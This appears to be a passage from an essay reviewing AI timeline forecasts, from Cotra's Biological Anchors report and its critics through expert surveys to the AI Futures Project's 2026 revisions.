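In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report known as Biological Anchors, which did much of what Armstrong and Sotala had asked for. It forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec and Kurzweil had mostly estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, whereas Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train one with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford it.

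She used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors:

- The lifetime anchor assumes that training takes as much calculation as a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds (about 32 years), that comes to 10^24 operations.
- The neural network anchors assume that developers train a network about as powerful as the brain, using known methods. These anchors come in three versions, depending on how long the network has to act before it finds out whether it did well.
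- The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, but with years of experience in each training example. It requires roughly 10^33 operations.
- The evolution anchor assumes that training has to repeat all the calculation done by the nervous systems of animals throughout evolution. Most of those animals were tiny worms. About 10^21 of them, each performing 10^4 operations a second for 10^16 seconds, give 10^41 operations.

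The neural network anchors depend heavily on how long each example lasts. Suppose a network performs 10^16 operations for each second of experience and needs 10^15 examples. If each example lasts one second, as when a model predicts a word and gets immediate feedback, training takes 10^31 operations. If each example lasts a day, because the network gets feedback only at the end of the day, training takes about 10^36.

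Cotra gave most of the weight to the neural network anchors and about 10% to the possibility that none of the anchors would be enough. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo reported that Cotra saw about a 50% chance that 10^35 operations would be enough with 2020 methods.

The report deals with missing ideas here by modeling a problem that needs a new method as one that needs more compute. This assumes that some affordable amount of compute can replace the idea. The assumption is reasonable for problems where more search can make up for missing ideas, as it did for Deep Blue, but it is harder to defend for an ability that nobody has seen a network learn at any scale.

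### How the anchors give a date

Three things bring the date closer in Cotra's model. Developers spend more on their largest training run, chips perform more operations for each dollar, and better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Multiplying the three yearly growth factors gives the growth of effective compute. If that growth stayed constant, the wait would be

years = log(compute required / compute available now) / log(yearly growth)

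OpenAI used about 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, so reaching 10^35 requires twelve tenfold increases. At growth of 3.6 times a year, this takes 12 / log10(3.6), or 21.6 years, reaching 10^35 in about 2041. At 10.7 times a year, it takes 11.7 years, reaching 10^35 in about 2031.

Cotra assumed that growth would slow, as any sensible model must. GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million to train. If spending on the largest run grew 2.5 times a year for twenty years, a single run would cost about $450 trillion, several times the world's annual output. She expected spending to rise quickly to about $1 billion by 2025, then more slowly until it reached about 1% of American GDP. She also assumed that progress in chips and algorithms would eventually level off. Largely for these reasons, her median date was in the early 2050s rather than 2041.

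### What went wrong

By 2026, a date in the 2050s looked much too late to most people who followed the subject. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, looks for the mistake. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson, whose earlier model counted only the years and effort since 1956, published a version of Cotra's model in which AI systems speed up research before AGI arrives. That change moved the median from 2053 to 2043, which still looked late.

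Alexander relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in these models with data from Epoch AI for 2020 to 2025. The table gives the yearly growth factors. Its last column gives the results of the simple formula for twelve orders of magnitude, with one input corrected at a time.

| Input | Model | Data | Years to cross twelve orders after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
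| Physical compute | about 2.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 | 13.1 |
| Both together (effective compute) | 3.6 | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Without any correction the formula gives 21.6 years, so most of the error came from algorithmic progress. When Crox put the corrected growth rates into Davidson's full model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Physical compute may have been even closer to the forecast than the table suggests. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under 10^26 operations, at most around 300 times as many as GPT-3. That is growth of no more than about 2.6 times a year over six years, slightly below the forecast rate. If these models are typical, algorithms contributed even more to progress than Crox's figures imply.

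Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. They measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra lowered this rate to roughly 1.3. She argued that researchers can directly improve a score on a narrow test, but nobody can yet measure progress on training a transformative model, and that such a model might require progress on several separate problems.

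Her adjustment accounts for the smaller part of the error. Even with algorithmic growth of 1.7 a year, the simple formula would give a wait of about 18 years. The larger mistake was to measure progress on a task that had become easy. As Astral Codex Ten explains, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, because researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains on the easy ones.

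The mistake made the date too late, whereas critics of optimistic forecasts would expect it to be too early, since they usually warn that forecasters take software progress for granted. Cotra took that warning seriously and reduced the growth rate because some problems might be hard, which moved her estimate further from what happened. She acknowledged that the figure was uncertain, writing that she had done "very little research" on it.

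However, the new data test only the model's assumption about how quickly effective compute grows. Nobody has yet found out how much of it AGI requires. Alexander is impressed that the corrected model's date of 2030 agrees with current opinion, but this is weak confirmation because many current forecasters rely on the same trends. At 10.7 times a year, developers would have covered a little over half of the twelve orders of magnitude by the end of 2026, and the forecast depends crucially on what the model assumes about the rest.

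Cotra's lifetime anchor has already failed. It implied that training transformative AI would take about 10^24 operations, but OpenAI used around twenty times as many to train GPT-4, which was not transformative in Cotra's sense. She had given this anchor very little weight.

Alexander thinks that the shortest neural network anchor has failed too, because AI systems that aren't AGI can already do tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's anchor concerns how long feedback takes to arrive during training, while METR measures the length of the tasks a trained network can do. Models that learned largely by predicting one token at a time now complete software tasks that take a person a day. If anything, this suggests that short training examples can teach models to do longer tasks than Cotra feared.

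### What the model's critics saw

Yudkowsky argued in December 2021 that comparisons with biology don't constrain the date, because engineers will not build a mind the way evolution did. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody could use that figure to work out when AGI will arrive. The largest anchor requires 10^17 times as much computation as the smallest.

Uncertainty about how much compute AGI requires matters less when effective compute grows quickly. If it grows 10.7 times a year, a forecaster who can't decide between 10^31 and 10^38 operations would be unsure of the date by about seven years, compared with nearly thirteen at the slower rate. So the anchors give a usable range of dates if the true requirement lies among them and growth continues. Yudkowsky's deeper objection, which applies at any growth rate, is that the true requirement may not lie among them.

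Yudkowsky also expected a change of method that Cotra's smooth curve for algorithmic progress couldn't represent. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, he thought, people would work hard enough on alternatives to find a better one first. This is the effort argument, made here by someone who thinks AGI will probably be a disaster. Astral Codex Ten judges that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, but that the new method has not appeared, since the move to reasoning models in 2024 was too small to count. His reasoning allowed for an earlier date through either a new method or faster progress with existing ones, and the existing ones turned out to be fast enough.

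Reasoning models are a less clear case than Alexander acknowledges, because no trend in Cotra's model predicted them. But they built on existing methods, so they are not really the kind of replacement Yudkowsky meant.

The discussion below Yudkowsky's essay contains the strongest defence of forecasting from compute. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied AI forecasts, pointed out that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. He argued that, whatever drove progress, compute deserved the most attention because it was the input that had changed most. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, replied that a steady number of researchers can still produce steadily better algorithms. She asked whether a simple 1960s chatbot like ELIZA could compete with GPT-3 on a computer of any size.

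Mark Xu, another AI safety researcher, suggested how both could be right. Each algorithm benefits from extra compute up to a point, then improves very little. A new algorithm extends the range over which compute helps, and researchers tend to find one soon after they have the compute to use it. This fits the history of the transformer well. But Kosoy saw no reason why the relation between compute and performance should stay the same across completely different algorithms, and the model depends on that.

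The same discussion contained evidence of the mistake that Alexander later found. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, reported an experiment comparing Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a modern program. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of Fritz's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than a thousand. By this measure, hardware mattered more. But old software could hardly reach the standard of 2015 on any realistic computer, so at that level software mattered much more. Hernandez and Brown had measured algorithmic progress at an old level of performance, but Cotra needed an estimate for a level that nobody had yet reached.

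The blogger nostalgebraist had a more practical criticism. He thought the report's length hid how much depended on a few inputs, above all on Moore's law continuing. Moore's law mattered little in the end, because the expected date came forward before chips could reach their limits. But he also noted, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on a single study of image classifiers, and he complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". That forecast was the weakest input, though he didn't say whether the true figure was higher or lower.

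Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, did guess the direction in 2022, when he had two more years of data. He also argued that the model's range of dates was too narrow because it used single values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. In the simple formula, rates of 1.3, 1.7 and 3 give waits of about 22, 18 and 13 years. A forecaster who considered all three plausible would have reported a much wider range. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical median.

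### Asking the experts

Other forecasts come from surveys. The best-known recent one is AI Impacts' 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues called it the most recent large survey. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

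The survey also asked when machines could take over every occupation. The median was 2116, 69 years later than the median for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues report that changes in wording can move the median by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

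The date for high-level machine intelligence, 2047, was thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. The growth of compute hadn't changed much in the year between the surveys, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT, so respondents were probably reacting to what they had seen AI do. That's not unreasonable, but it makes their answers hard to use as independent evidence. The survey measured opinions carefully, but respondents did not have to say which problems they thought remained or why those problems would be solved by 2047. Every step between present systems and that date therefore rests on their judgement.

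A smaller panel gave slightly later dates in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts a system as AGI if it does at least 90% of the tasks in every desk job better than nine out of ten professionals, at no more than five times their cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, said 2047.

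The 2050 date doesn't account for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Combining the two medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and an even chance by some time in the late 2050s. That is later than Cotra's original forecast, even though these forecasters had seen six more years of progress.

The experts' answers about the near future show how far they were from simply extending the trends. On 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that any AI could complete 80% of the time took people an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Within three weeks, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts expected eight-hour tasks by 2030. But going from three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings, so at one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight-hour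 tasks in early 2027.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes an earlier finding that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three well-known tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. What the leaders promised in six months generally took between six and eighteen. Todd's own forecast, published in March 2025, was also too slow.

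Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median one-year forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Many of those forecasters were junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI by 2040. Their success lends limited support to people who give early dates, because predicting a test score a year ahead mainly requires a sense of how fast existing methods are improving, while forecasting AGI also requires knowing what those methods can't do.

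### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed recent forecasts, and its revisions show what moves the dates. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over programming and then research, and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. By the end of 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%.

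The dates moved earlier again when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) changed Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

The forecast combined the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, with a judgement of how long those tasks must become before AI can replace the engineers. New data had persuaded Kokotajlo that the length was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered the required length from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

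At one doubling every four months, going from an hour and a half to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about ten doublings, or three and a half years, and ends in late 2029. The doublings have to get faster to reach that length by mid-2028. By August the group had serious doubts about this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which task length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. They also noted that people strongly disagree about how much the trend will speed up, which can lead to vastly different dates. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the engineers' work.

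The largest change came on 10 November 2026, in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use that assessment in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI's help now multiplies the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

All of the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. By then, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

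| What they extend into the future | Date | What has to remain true |
|---|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July to September 2027 | Judgement keeps improving at the recent rate until it passes the best people |
| The gain in output that staff report from using AI | Mid 2028 | Staff judge the gain correctly, and it grows exponentially |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | The last tasks are no harder to automate than the trend implies |
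| The extra gain in output from each point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more than the one before |
| The group's full model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | The model is sound, although the estimate surprised it |

The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it looks, because most of the methods use recent data from the same company. The last method also uses a model that gave less than a 4% chance to an outcome that then happened, so the few runs that predicted it may have been right for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

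Forecasts based on Anthropic's figures depend heavily on how hard the last part of the work is to automate. A straight line through the shares of its AI research that Claude led in February and August 2026 (about 1% and 26%) reaches 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve, which is how new technologies often spread, reaches 99% by about June 2027. Both dates depend on the remaining work being similar in kind to the work already automated. If choosing the direction of research, which people still mostly do, takes judgement that models learn slowly, Claude's share could level off well before 100%.

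If Anthropic's true speed-up is only 1.3, which METR considers possible, and AI still accounts for 80% of it, AI would multiply the pace by about 1.2 instead of 1.7. The group's November forecast would then lose much of its support.

No trend covers the further step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything. The AI researchers would have to quickly solve problems such as continual learning. This part of the forecast again relies on the effort argument, and Erdil's date of 2040 comes largely from doubting that argument.

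Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, and links such changes to AI speeding up research. The speed-up at Anthropic has been roughly measured, but the idea that it will turn into what the article calls a "runaway loop" is a belief.

Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasters have almost no resolved forecasts by which to judge their own reliability. The November update will soon provide one. Its central forecast will have failed if Anthropic and its competitors still depend on human researchers to direct their most important work at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed the companies down.
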